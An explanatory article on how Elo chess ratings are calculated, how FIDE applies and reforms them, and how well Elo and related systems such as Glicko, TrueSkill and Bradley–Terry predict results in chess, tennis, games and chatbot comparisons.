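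Overconfidence about their general strength can't easily explain why players rejected the master's answers. The rated players averaged 1490, so even if they overestimated themselves by 89 points, as the players in Heck and colleagues' study did, they would still have placed themselves about 750 points below him. They may have trusted their reading of a particular position more than their rating justified. They may have become attached to answers they had already worked out, or preferred to decide for themselves. Bouacida and colleagues could not determine which of these explanations applied, though players who said in a questionnaire that they liked being in control were no more likely to keep their answers.

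## How is an Elo rating calculated?

The International Master who advised the chess players in Lebanon was rated 2335, a single number that condenses the results of many games.

Before Elo's system, the US Chess Federation used one that the chess organiser Kenneth Harkness introduced in 1950. A player's new rating was the average rating of their opponents in a tournament, plus 10 points for each percentage point they scored above 50, or minus 10 for each point below. A player rated 1500 who lost every game to opponents averaging 2100 would therefore be rated 2100 − 500 = 1600, gaining 100 points by losing. Elo replaced Harkness's linear formula with a curve based on probability. The US federation adopted his system in 1960, and the International Chess Federation (FIDE) followed in 1970.

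Most sports ratings simply award points to the winner (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019, *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*). Elo's system also considers how strong the two players were before the game.

### The two formulas

Suppose player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B. A's expected score, *E*, is:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the average result the ratings predict for A, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. B's expected score is 1 − *E*. After the game, each player's rating changes as follows:

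new rating = old rating + *K*(*S* − *E*)

Here *S* is the player's actual score in the game, *E* is the expected score, and *K* is a constant that sets how far one game can move a rating.

Suppose a player rated 1800 beats one rated 2000, and *K* is 20. The winner's expected score was 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. The winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), which is about 15 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. Their new ratings are 1815 and 1985. If the favourite had won, each rating would have changed by only about 5 points.

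| Rating gap | Expected score of higher-rated player | Expected score of lower-rated player | Points the higher-rated player gains by winning (*K* = 20) | Points the lower-rated player gains by winning (*K* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 18.2 |

These gains and losses balance when the ratings are right. If the 1800 player scores 24 per cent against opponents rated 2000, the gains of 15 points cancel the losses of 5. If that player is actually as strong as the opponents, they will score 50 per cent and gain about 5 points a game on average at first, then less as the rating gap closes.

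A player's total rating change is *K* times the sum of the differences between their actual and expected scores. So if a player with a *K* of 20 rises by 50 points over 250 games, their score averaged only 0.01 per game more than predicted. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) uses this kind of argument to show that Elo's predictions are right on average for every player who plays often enough, even if the results don't follow the formula. But a player might still regularly beat the prediction against one opponent and fall short of it against another, because errors can cancel out in an average.

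### What K does

A large *K* lets a rating catch up quickly with a player who has improved, but it also makes the rating jump about after lucky wins and unlucky losses. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, gives approximate formulas for both effects. On the chess scale, they give these figures:

| *K* | Games needed to close 63% of the gap between a player's rating and true level | Typical random error once the rating has settled |
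|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 29 points |
| 20 | 35 | 42 points |
| 40 | 17 | 59 points |

Doubling *K* halves the time a rating takes to adjust but multiplies its random error by about 1.4. In simulations with 30 players, Szczecinski found that the formula for the error worked well when *K* averaged 20 and slightly underestimated the variation when *K* was 60.

Because of the random error, a small rating gap is weak evidence that one player is stronger than another. If both players have a *K* of 10, as top grandmasters do, a gap of about 42 points gives an 84 per cent chance that the higher-rated player is really stronger. In January 2026, Gukesh was 28 points ahead of Sindarov, which by the same calculation gives about a 75 per cent chance that he was stronger. These figures assume games without draws. Draws make results less variable, so grandmasters' ratings should be somewhat steadier. Szczecinski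 notes that in March 2026 fewer than 20 points separated each of the world's top 20 players from the next, too little to say confidently who was best.

No single *K* suits everyone. A child who improves every month needs a large one, and a professional whose strength has barely changed for years needs a small one. *K* can also shrink over time. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* tried several step sizes, which play the role of *K*, on comparisons between AI chatbots. With the largest step size, the ratings settled fastest but gave the worst predictions. Steps that shrank over time gave smoother ratings that took longer to settle.

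### How draws count

A draw counts as half a win. In the game between the players rated 1800 and 2000, a draw would have moved about 5 points from the stronger player to the weaker one.

This means that an expected score is not the same as a chance of winning. A player with an expected score of 0.24 might win 24 per cent of games and lose the rest, or draw 48 per cent and never win. Elo's formulas don't distinguish between these cases, but Szczecinski and Djebbi worked out a model of draws that fits them exactly. It is as if each game consisted of two hidden contests, and A had probability *E* of winning each. A wins the game by winning both contests and draws by winning one. The probabilities are then:

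- win: *E*²
- draw: 2*E*(1 − *E*)
- loss: (1 − *E*)²

For the player rated 1800, this gives a 5.8 per cent chance of a win, 36.5 per cent of a draw and 57.7 per cent of a loss. It also implies that two equal players would draw half their games, whether beginners or grandmasters. But draws are more common among strong chess players, and only about a quarter of English Premier League football matches were draws over ten seasons. Szczecinski and Djebbi proposed a version of Elo with an adjustable draw rate, though it predicted results in their football data only slightly better than standard Elo.

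### Why only differences have meaning

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every expected score unchanged. In an interview for *Changes in FIDE Chess Ratings in 2024* (Krunic, 2024), the computer scientist Ken Regan explained that a given difference should also mean the same at every level. A player rated 1658 should do as well against one rated 1398 as a player rated 2658 does against one rated 2398. Both gaps are 260 points, so the expected score is 0.82 in each case.

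The size of a point is arbitrary too. FIFA, football's world governing body, adopted a form of Elo in 2018 but uses 600 in the formula where chess uses 400. A 200-point lead therefore gives a national football team an expected score of 0.68, compared with 0.76 for a chess player.

Suppose two islands each start a chess league, give everyone a rating of 1500 and never play each other. If every player has the same *K*, each game takes as many points from one player as it gives to the other, so both leagues will always average 1500, even if one island is full of masters and the other of beginners. A player rated 1700 on one island could be far weaker than a player rated 1400 on the other. Games between the islands would reveal this, but more games within each league would not. The software behind *RankJudge* (2026), a paper on using AI models as judges, gives a warning if its comparisons have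 split into unconnected groups like these.

National chess federations that keep their own ratings can have this problem. Switzerland planned to end its national rating in December 2025 and convert the final Swiss ratings of players who had no FIDE rating (FIDE, 2025). The two sets of ratings differed by only 9 points on average at the time. Other Swiss players already had FIDE ratings, which linked the two pools.

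FIDE has separate ratings for standard, rapid and blitz chess, which allow different amounts of thinking time. It also plans one for Chess960, in which the pieces start in a random arrangement, according to ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026). A blitz rating of 2500 describes a position in a different pool from a standard rating of 2500.

### A running estimate of the Bradley–Terry model

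In 1952, several years before Elo designed his system, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for comparing things in pairs. It gives each player a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each player's strength is 10^(rating/400), this chance equals Elo's expected score and depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. For example, a rating of 1800 corresponds to a strength of about 31,600 and a rating of 2000 to 100,000, so the lower-rated player's expected score is 31,600 divided by 131,600, or 0.24.

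Elo's update is also a way of estimating these strengths. Statisticians often judge an estimate by its likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the results that actually happened. They usually work with the logarithm, so that they can add up the figures for separate games instead of multiplying them. For one game without a draw, the log-likelihood is:

ℓ = *S* ln *E* + (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *E*)

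The next step is to find how fast this changes when A's rating rises. Raising R_A by a tiny amount raises *E* by *cE*(1 − *E*) times that amount, where *c* is ln 10 / 400, or about 0.0058. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore:

*c*[*S*(1 − *E*) − (1 − *S*)*E*] = *c*(*S* − *E*)

This slope is the *S* − *E* in Elo's update, multiplied by a constant. Each update therefore moves the two ratings in the direction that makes the latest result more likely, by an amount proportional to the slope. In the worked game, the update raises the weaker player's predicted probability of winning from 24 to 27 per cent. The change is small because one game is weak evidence. Statisticians call this method stochastic gradient ascent.

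Szczecinski shows that the match is exact only for the logistic curve, the S-shaped curve in the formula above. Elo originally used the normal, or bell, curve, and FIDE's official table still follows it. The two curves are nearly the same for small gaps, but at a gap of 400 points the table gives an expected score of 0.92, compared with 0.91 from the logistic curve. With the normal curve, the true slope includes an extra factor that Elo left out. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) derives this factor. If a step along the true slope were the same size as Elo's update for equal players, it would be about 27 per cent larger at a 400-point gap. Szczecinski considers the difference unimportant in practice, since each step is only approximate.

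Elo did not present his update as a way of maximising likelihood, but other researchers later showed the connection. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) proposes the name "Bradley–Terry–Élő models" because the Bradley–Terry model and Elo's method use the same prediction rule. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) shows that if results follow the Bradley–Terry model, Elo's simple updates estimate the players' strengths at a rate competitive with the best methods available.

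### Fitting all the games at once

A statistician can also find the ratings that make the whole record of results most likely, instead of updating ratings after each game. At those ratings, the slope of the likelihood is zero for every player, so each player's total expected score equals their actual score. If A has won three of four games against B and neither has played anyone else, A's expected score must be 0.75 per game, which puts A 191 points above B.

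With many players, a computer has to find the answer in stages. In the method that *RankJudge* uses, the new strength of player *i* is:

*w*ᵢ / Σ [*n*ᵢₖ / (θᵢ + θₖ)]

Here *w*ᵢ is the number of games *i* has won, *n*ᵢₖ is the number *i* has played against opponent *k*, and θᵢ and θₖ are the current estimates of their strengths. The sum covers all of *i*'s opponents. The program repeats this calculation for every player until the strengths stop changing, then converts them to the Elo scale.

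The two methods can disagree because Elo depends on the order of the games. Suppose two players start at 1500 with a *K* of 20, A wins the first five games, and B wins the next five. Elo leaves B about 23 points ahead, because each of B's wins came against a player with a higher or nearly equal rating. Fitting all ten games at once gives them equal ratings. Elo's answer is more useful if B has been improving, but if neither player has changed, the order is due to chance and the ratings should be equal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fitting everything at once when the full record is available. A chess federation whose players improve and decline over decades would need to give old games less weight in such a fit.

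Fitting all games at once also fails for a player who has won every game. A higher rating always fits those results better, so the best estimate is infinite. Elo avoids this because each win adds at most *K* points.

### Glicko and TrueSkill

An Elo rating doesn't show whether it is based on 20 games or 2,000. Its reliability can be estimated by repeatedly drawing games at random from the record, allowing repeats, and recalculating the ratings from each new set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests doing this 1,000 times and reporting the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

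The Glicko system, which the statistician Mark Glickman published in 1995, gives each player a rating and a "rating deviation" that measures the rating's uncertainty. A player rated 1800 with a deviation of 50 probably has a true level between about 1700 and 1900. The deviation shrinks as the player completes games and grows while they are inactive.

In effect, Glicko replaces *K* with a step size that depends on how uncertain the ratings are. Suppose again that a player rated 1800 beats one rated 2000, and that the loser's deviation is 50. If the winner's deviation is also 50, the winner gains about 11 points. If it is 200, perhaps because the winner has returned after years away, the gain is about 139 points and the deviation falls to 180. The winner gains less when the opponent's rating is uncertain, because the win is then weaker evidence of the winner's strength.

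While a player is inactive, the square of their deviation rises by the same amount each rating period. If a deviation takes 30 idle periods to grow from 50 to 350, Glicko's usual starting value for new players, it reaches about 206 after the first ten. Glickman's later version, Glicko-2, which the chess site Lichess uses, also estimates how erratic each player's results are.

Both systems are designed for contests between two players. In 2006, Microsoft Research published TrueSkill, a system for online video games, where several people or teams may compete at once. It also records an average skill and an uncertainty for each player. TrueSkill treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, so a win is evidence about all of them. The most uncertain ratings change the most. If one member's uncertainty is four times a teammate's, their rating moves 16 times as far, because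 the change is proportional to the square of the uncertainty.

Adding up team members' performances leaves out how well they work together. If two people always play on the same team, their results can show how good they are as a pair but not which of them is better.

TrueSkill treats the finishing order of a game with many players as a chain of comparisons, in which first place beat second, second beat third, and so on. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) explains how the Bradley–Terry model can handle such games too. A player's chance of coming first is their strength divided by everyone's combined strength, and the same rule applies to second place among the remaining players. If three players have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the strongest comes first half the time. The second-strongest then beats the weakest two times in three, so all three finish in order of strength one time in three.

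### The chess federation's current rules

FIDE still uses Elo's method, with many practical rules added. The main regulations, which FIDE (2023) approved that December, have applied since March 2024. On the first day of each month, it publishes a new list that adds up the rating changes from each player's recent games. *K* depends on the player:

- 40 for new players until they have completed 30 games, and for players under 2300 until the end of the year in which they turn 18
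- 20 for other players who have never reached 2400
- 10 for players who have reached 2400, even if they later drop below it

FIDE lowers *K* if *K* multiplied by the number of games a player plays in a month would exceed 700. For example, someone who plays 50 games in a month can have a *K* of at most 14. Opponents with different values of *K* don't gain and lose the same number of points. If a 17-year-old rated 1800 beats an adult rated 2000, the teenager gains about 30 points and the adult loses about 15.

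To get a first rating, newcomers need at least five games against rated opponents, which can be spread over several tournaments and up to 26 months. FIDE then adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. It averages the ratings of all the opponents, real and imaginary, and adds or subtracts the points its table gives for the player's percentage score. Suppose a newcomer scores three and a half points from five games against opponents averaging 1700. With the imaginary draws, the opponents average 1729 and the score is four and a half out of seven, or 64 per cent. The table gives 102 points for that score, so the newcomer's first rating is 1831.

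The imaginary draws matter most for extreme scores. Without them, a newcomer who won all five games would have an infinite rating by the strict formula, or 2500 by FIDE's table, which counts a perfect score as an 800-point advantage. With the two draws added, the rating is about 2038. No first rating can be above 2200, and players whose ratings fall below 1400 become unrated.

The draws and the 1400 floor were part of a reform that FIDE based on work by the statistician Jeff Sonas. FIDE said that earlier rule changes had caused deflation, in which ratings fall although players are no weaker. It therefore gave every player rated below 2000 a one-off increase of 40 per cent of the gap between their rating and 2000, so 1500 became 1700 and 1000 became 1400. About 350,000 players gained points, according to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*.

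Players rated below 2000 stayed in the same order, but the gaps between their ratings shrank. For example, ratings of 1500 and 1600 became 1700 and 1760, which lowered the stronger player's expected score against the weaker one from 0.64 to 0.59.

FIDE has also changed which games count. For a game to count toward a standard rating, the regulations require that each player have at least 120 minutes for 60 moves if either player is rated 2400 or above, 90 minutes if either is rated 1800 or above, and 60 minutes otherwise. In 2026, FIDE began letting approved major tournaments use 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, which comes to 75 minutes over 60 moves. In October, ChessBase's *FIDE General Assembly adopts resolution on shorter time controls* (2026) reported that the FIDE Council planned to allow 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move without special approval. The decisions FIDE (2026) listed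 up to 24 November do not change the rating formula.

FIDE most recently changed the formula in October 2025, for games between very unequal players. For most players, it treats any rating gap above 400 points as 400, so the favourite's expected score never exceeds 0.92 and a grandmaster with a *K* of 10 gains at least 0.8 points from every win. Friedel (2025) reports in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, had just gained nine points from 11 wins against opponents rated as low as 1800. FIDE now uses the full gap for players rated 2650 or above, which it said would affect about 70 grandmasters. Since December 2024, rapid and blitz games haven't counted at all if either player is rated above 2600 and the gap is 600 points or more, according to *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*.

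Sonas told Friedel that the new rule for standard chess may go too far. In 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents below 2000, the favourites scored 96.5 per cent. At that rate, a grandmaster would typically score 12.5 points from 13 such games. The expected score under the old rule was about 12, so the grandmaster would gain 5 rating points. FIDE's table gives the favourite an expected score of 1.0 per game for any gap above 735, so under the new rule the expected score is 13 and the grandmaster would lose 5 points. A player rated just below 2650, to whom the old rule still applies, would therefore gain 5 points for the same result that would make a player rated 2650 lose 5. Sonas suggested capping the gap at 500 or 600 points instead, which would give expected scores of 0.96 or 0.98 per game.

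## How well do ratings predict results, and when do they mislead?

Sonas could question FIDE's new rule because he had the results of 199 lopsided games to compare with the formula's predictions. With many more games, the same kind of comparison can test a whole rating system.

### Predicting games the ratings haven't used

A fair test calculates ratings from earlier games and uses them to predict later ones, because a system that had already used a result could match it without learning anything general about the players. Elo is easy to test because it predicts each game before updating the ratings. As Szczecinski points out, every game in a record can therefore serve as a test.

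Counting how often the higher-rated player wins treats a prediction of 51 per cent the same as one of 99 per cent. Log loss takes the probabilities into account. For a game without a draw, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the system gave the actual result, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a system that gave the winner an 80 per cent chance scores 0.22, and one that gave the winner 20 per cent scores 1.61. A system that gives each player a 50 per cent chance in every game scores 0.69.

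A calibration test can show where a rating system goes wrong, which log loss doesn't. The tester groups games by rating gap and compares the average expected score in each group with the average actual score.

### The contests to beat Elo

In 2010, Sonas organised a public contest on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions. Entrants received about 65,000 chess results and had to predict 7,809 later games. Sonas entered Elo's method as a benchmark. It led for a few hours, but after a week it was 14th of 80 entries, according to The Week in Chess's *Elo vs The Rest of the World (Rating System Competition)*.

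The winning system, described in *How I won the "Chess Ratings: Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition* (Sismanis, 2010), still gave each player a single rating. It gave recent games more weight and added about 35 points to the rating of whoever played white and so moved first. It also pulled each player's rating towards the average rating of their opponents. Tournament players usually meet others of about their own strength, so a rating far from that average may reflect a few lucky results. Many rival systems fitted such chance results too closely. Entrants could see their scores on a fifth of the hidden games, and the systems that led on those games often did worse on the rest.

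A second contest in 2011 was much larger. *The Deloitte/FIDE Chess Rating Challenge* (Sonas, 2011) describes how 189 teams used about two million games from 1999 to 2009 to predict 88,000 games from early 2010. Elo came 80th, but some entrants had found that they could infer some of the results from the list of pairings. Many tournaments pair players who have similar scores so far, so a player who met unusually strong opponents had probably been winning.

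Sonas closed the loophole and tested the best systems on 112,837 games from the following three months. He measured log loss using base-10 logarithms, so a coin flip scored 0.301. Elo scored 0.257, and the average of the two best systems' predictions scored 0.248, an improvement over a coin flip about a fifth larger than Elo's. No system could get close to zero, because a draw has a loss of 0.301 even when the forecast is a perfect expected score of one half.

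### Gaps that were too wide

Elo chess ratings also overestimated how well stronger players would score against weaker ones. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024), the report behind FIDE's 2024 reform, compared expected and actual scores over five years of standard games. Players with a 200-point advantage should have scored 76 per cent but scored 68 per cent, which the formula would predict for a gap of about 131 points. Players rated near 1000 should have scored 8 per cent against opponents near 1400 but scored 19 per cent.

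Ratings in the middle of the range were too spread out. Players near 1600, for example, did worse than expected against weaker opponents and better than expected against stronger ones. Sonas found that between 1000 and 2000, real differences in performance were only about 60 per cent as large as the differences in published ratings. In Krunic's *Interview with Ken Regan* (2024), Regan agreed, adding that games between players rated above 2000 were relatively free of the problem.

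The ratings could still put players in the right order, so the fault was in their calibration rather than their discrimination, which made it fairly easy to correct. FIDE moved the ratings of all players below 2000 closer together. Its *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) says the aim was to make expected scores match the tables in FIDE's handbook. In Sonas's simulation using games from 2022 and 2023, the change removed about two-thirds of the error.

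Elo also doesn't account for stronger players drawing more often. Olson's *Chess tournament games and Elo ratings*, an analysis of more than 675,000 games, reports that the share of draws rises from about 20 per cent among novices to 50 per cent among experts. The International Correspondence Chess Federation, whose players send each other their moves, replaced its Elo-based system in 2023. Its new system makes the chance of a draw depend on the players' strength, according to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025).

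### Predicting tennis matches

Researchers can test tennis ratings in the same way, without draws to complicate the scoring. In *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting*, Clegg and Cartlidge (2025) report results for standard Elo on men's matches from 2016 to 2020. The average squared difference between its probabilities and the results was 0.206, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. A version of Elo that accounted for margin of victory reduced this error to 0.204, and a method based on the network of past results reduced it to 0.194.

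Bookmakers predict tennis results a little better than Elo does. Clegg and Cartlidge cite a 2016 comparison in which a tennis version of Elo picked 70 per cent of winners and a consensus of bookmakers picked 72 per cent. Betting odds can reflect news such as an injury, but a rating doesn't reflect it until the player starts losing.

### How many games a comparison needs

Even when a rating system is well calibrated, it takes many games to show that one player is better than another. Suppose two players are 50 points apart and never draw. The stronger player's expected score, *E*, is about 0.57. To rule out equal strength at the usual 95 per cent level, the actual score has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above 0.5. The standard error, which is the typical size of luck in an average score, is √(*E*(1 − *E*)/*n*) after *n* games. The number of games needed is therefore:

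*n* = 1.96² × *E*(1 − *E*) / (*E* − 0.5)²

For a 50-point gap, this gives about 185 games. But over 185 games, the stronger player will fall short of the threshold by chance about half the time. It takes about 380 games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

| Rating gap | Expected score | Games for the expected result to reach the threshold | Games for an 80% chance of reaching it |
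|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 11 | 27 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 46 | 98 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 185 | 380 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 1,160 | 2,370 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of games needed. Draws make results less variable, so if half the games were draws and the expected score stayed the same, about half as many games would be enough.

Few pairs of players meet 185 times, so rating systems use each player's games against everyone else. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the system infers that A would usually beat C and estimates how often. This estimate relies on the Bradley–Terry model, so its accuracy depends on how closely real games follow that model.

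### Why a wrong model can still predict well

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the model on eight sets of results. Seven came from games: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, the strategy game StarCraft, the card game Hearthstone, and renju, in which players try to get five stones in a row. The eighth was a set of people's votes on which of two AI chatbots gave the better answer.

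The researchers split each set at random into two halves and calculated ratings from the first half. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the second half twice, once by itself and once with the first-half ratings as extra information. If the model were right, these ratings would improve the fit only by chance. They improved it significantly in six of the eight sets. For the other two, Hearthstone and the chatbots, the researchers tried a different test, which rejected the model. Running a second test after the first finds nothing makes a false rejection more likely, but a further test that followed the order of the games rejected the model in all eight sets.

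These results don't show how inaccurate the model is, because with millions of games a test can detect errors too small to matter. Tang and colleagues also found signs that players' strengths or the pairings changed over time. When they recalculated the chess ratings after shuffling the games into 100 random orders, the ratings from the true order stood out from the rest.

Even so, Elo predicted results well. The researchers compared it with two more flexible systems that allow for cycles of results. One describes each player with several numbers, and the other keeps a separate win rate for every pair of players. The table gives some of their log losses; a coin flip would score 0.693.

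| Results | Average games per player | Elo | Several numbers per player | A win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 | not reported |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | not reported |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbots | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

In Go, the system with several numbers per player beat plain Elo. But TrueSkill, which gives each player a single skill rating as Elo does, beat both with a score of 0.632. TrueSkill also did best in chess.

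The flexible systems did badly in tennis because they had too little data. The tennis set has 7,245 players, who could form about 26 million pairs, but only 190,230 matches. More than 99 per cent of the pairs had never met, so the system that keeps a win rate for each pair could only give each player a 50 per cent chance in most new match-ups. Elo estimates only 7,245 numbers, one for each player, and every match provides data for two of them.

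Tang and colleagues divide a system's total loss into the loss it would have had with the best fixed ratings, chosen with hindsight, and the extra loss from having to learn the ratings along the way, which they call regret. A more flexible system can reduce the first part by describing more complicated patterns, but it usually has a larger regret. They showed that if Elo's rating updates shrink at a suitable rate, its average regret is at most a constant times √(players/games), even when results don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. For a fixed number of players, quadrupling the number of games halves this limit.

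When players have few games each, regret matters most and Elo tends to predict best. With enough games, the flexible systems can catch up. Both beat Elo on Hearthstone, which has only 27 competitors, each a type of card deck. The system with several numbers per player also beat Elo on Go when the researchers kept only the 480 most active players. The chatbot votes were the densest data, but flexibility didn't help because a single rating per chatbot fitted almost as well.

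### Rock, paper, scissors

A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle, however much data there is. Suppose three programs play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one always paper and one always scissors. If they all meet equally often, each wins half its games and their ratings end up roughly equal. Elo then gives each program about a 50 per cent chance in every game, although anyone who knows the programs can predict every result.

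Statisticians call such a cycle intransitivity, and it can also make the ratings depend on who plays whom. Suppose Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock, but each only 75 per cent of the time. If Rock and Paper never meet, Elo will put Rock about 191 points above Scissors and Scissors about 191 points above Paper. It will then give Rock a 90 per cent chance of beating Paper, though the true figure is 25 per cent. If instead Scissors and Paper never meet, Paper will have the highest rating.

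Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved a general version of this. As long as the pairings connect all the players and don't change, exactly one set of ratings makes Elo's expected changes zero. But unless the true strengths fit the model exactly, a different pattern of pairings can lead to different final ratings, and playing more games with the same pairings doesn't remove the discrepancy.

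Cycles also appear in real sports. Clegg and Cartlidge give an example from tennis, in which Rafael Nadal won 24 of his 40 matches against Roger Federer, Federer won 19 of 21 against Nikolay Davydenko, and Davydenko won 6 of 11 against Nadal. Davydenko's record against Nadal is weak evidence of a true cycle, because a player with a 40 per cent chance of winning each match would win at least 6 of 11 about a quarter of the time.

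To see whether cycles could improve predictions, Clegg and Cartlidge trained a neural network on a map of who had beaten whom. By itself, the network was no more accurate than Weighted Elo, a version of Elo that accounts for how many games each player won within a match. Combining the two forecasts gave significantly better predictions than Weighted Elo alone, and there was some evidence that the gain was larger for players involved in cycles. So the pattern of past results contains some information that ratings miss, but ratings already capture most of what is predictable.

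### The right order with the wrong gaps

Players can have a consistent order and still not fit the model, because the model requires rating gaps to add up. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 60 per cent of the time. A 60 per cent chance corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so A should be about 140 points above C and beat C 69 per cent of the time, not 60. Results like these are transitive but not additive. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel argued in a 2023 paper, which Tang and colleagues cite, that real games are generally like this.

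The Bradley–Terry model multiplies odds along a chain of players. Nadal's 24–16 tennis record against Federer and Federer's 19–2 record against Davydenko would therefore give Davydenko only about a 7 per cent chance of beating Nadal, yet he won more than half their matches. Even if Nadal was the stronger player, his advantage was probably much smaller than the chain implies. Clegg and Cartlidge chose this example to illustrate a cycle, so it makes such failures look more common than they are. Records from different courts and years also may not be comparable.

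Non-additive results can make Elo put players in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with five players, four of whom matter here:

- Ann beats Bob 60 per cent of the time.
- Against Cat, Ann wins 70 per cent of the time and Bob wins 60 per cent.
- Against Dan, Ann and Bob both win 99 per cent of the time.
- Cat beats Dan 51 per cent of the time.

Suppose Ann is at least as good as Bob against everyone, but Ann plays only Cat and Bob plays only Dan, while Cat and Dan play each other. Ann scores 70 per cent against Cat, and Bob scores 99 per cent against Dan. Cat and Dan look almost equal, so Bob's score seems far better than Ann's. Given enough games, Elo rates Bob about 640 points above Ann. Checking the ratings' statistical uncertainty would not reveal the mistake, because both ratings would be precise.

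Tang and colleagues show that the best-fitting ratings put players in the right order if opponents are chosen at random and each player's advantage is consistent. In most of their datasets, however, stronger players tended to meet stronger opponents. The risk of a wrong order is greatest when only a few games connect two groups of players.

### Ratings that drift

A rating system also can't detect an improvement that all players share. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) points out that if everyone improved equally, the differences between players would stay the same. Ratings from different decades are therefore hard to compare.

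*Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) reports that only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov had ratings above 2700 in the early 1970s, while 35 players did in July 2026. The number of rated players also grew, from 555 to about 560,000. Howard cites analyses of players' moves which suggest that a 2700 player today is about as strong as one in 1971. If so, the increase reflects more players of that standard rather than inflation, in which ratings rise although players are no stronger.

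Among lower-rated players, the problem has been deflation. Suppose a child rated 1500 has improved quickly and is now as strong as an adult rated 1900. A draw between them would be a fair result, but the formula gives the adult an expected score of 0.92. Lichess calculates that, with a *K* of 20, the adult loses 8.4 points for a draw despite playing as well as before. The adult is now slightly underrated too, and will take points from the next opponents.

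Sonas traced much of the deflation to newcomers' first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, players who started between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 rated games, so they had probably started too low. Players who started above 2000 tended to lose points, and the two errors roughly balanced. After 2015, far more people entered at the bottom than at the top, and they took points from established players. The number of players rated 2200 or above stayed between about 20,000 and 21,000 from 2010 on, although the total number of rated players was growing rapidly.

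It's too early to say whether the 2024 reform stopped this. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) argues that ratings above 2000 have continued to fall, and notes that the average of all ratings is declining while about 3,500 new players join each month. The falling average by itself proves little, because newcomers weaker than existing players would lower it even if every rating were accurate.

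*How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (Leonelli, 2026) compares tennis champions across 197,926 men's matches from 1968 to 2025 by measuring each player against those ranked 10th to 100th at the same time. By that measure, Novak Djokovic at his peak stood further above his contemporaries than any other player since 1968, while Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal could not be distinguished from Björn Borg, John McEnroe and Ivan Lendl. The comparison can't show who would have won a match between players from different eras, because the whole field may have improved.

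### A high rating from prison

Someone who controls the pairings can also inflate a rating deliberately. Howard describes how Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner, reached second place on the US Chess Federation's rating list in 1997, with a rating of 2789. He had organised many events among a small group of low-rated prisoners and gained hundreds of points by beating them.

A writer who examined Bloodgood's games put his real strength at no more than 2300. If that is right, Bloodgood would have scored only about 6 per cent against a genuine 2789 player, although the formula predicted 50 per cent. Each win over a weak opponent brings few points, but a player who can arrange unlimited games of this kind can collect many. FIDE worried about a milder version of this when it removed the 400-point limit for top grandmasters.

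### Testing chess skill without a game

Bloodgood's moves gave a better idea of his strength than his results did. Psychologists have developed a way to measure chess skill that doesn't require an opponent. Van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2005), in *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise*, introduced the Amsterdam Chess Test, which takes about an hour. bjbalas (2024), in *Science of Chess*, describes its five parts:

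- choosing the best move in a series of positions, with 30 seconds for each
- predicting each move of a real game played in 1986
- recalling which piece stood on a particular square
- answering multiple-choice questions about chess
- completing a questionnaire about motivation

The researchers gave the test to 259 players at a Dutch tournament in 1998 and compared their scores with their Elo ratings over the ten years centred on that date. The correlations were generally good, though they varied between tasks. Choosing the best move was an especially useful measure of strength, and remembering positions was the next most useful.

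These correlations are evidence that Elo ratings measure something lasting about the players, not just who happened to play whom. They are not a fully independent check, because the researchers also used Elo ratings to decide whether their test was valid. The two measures could also agree closely even if both missed the same part of chess skill, such as staying calm in the fifth hour of a game.

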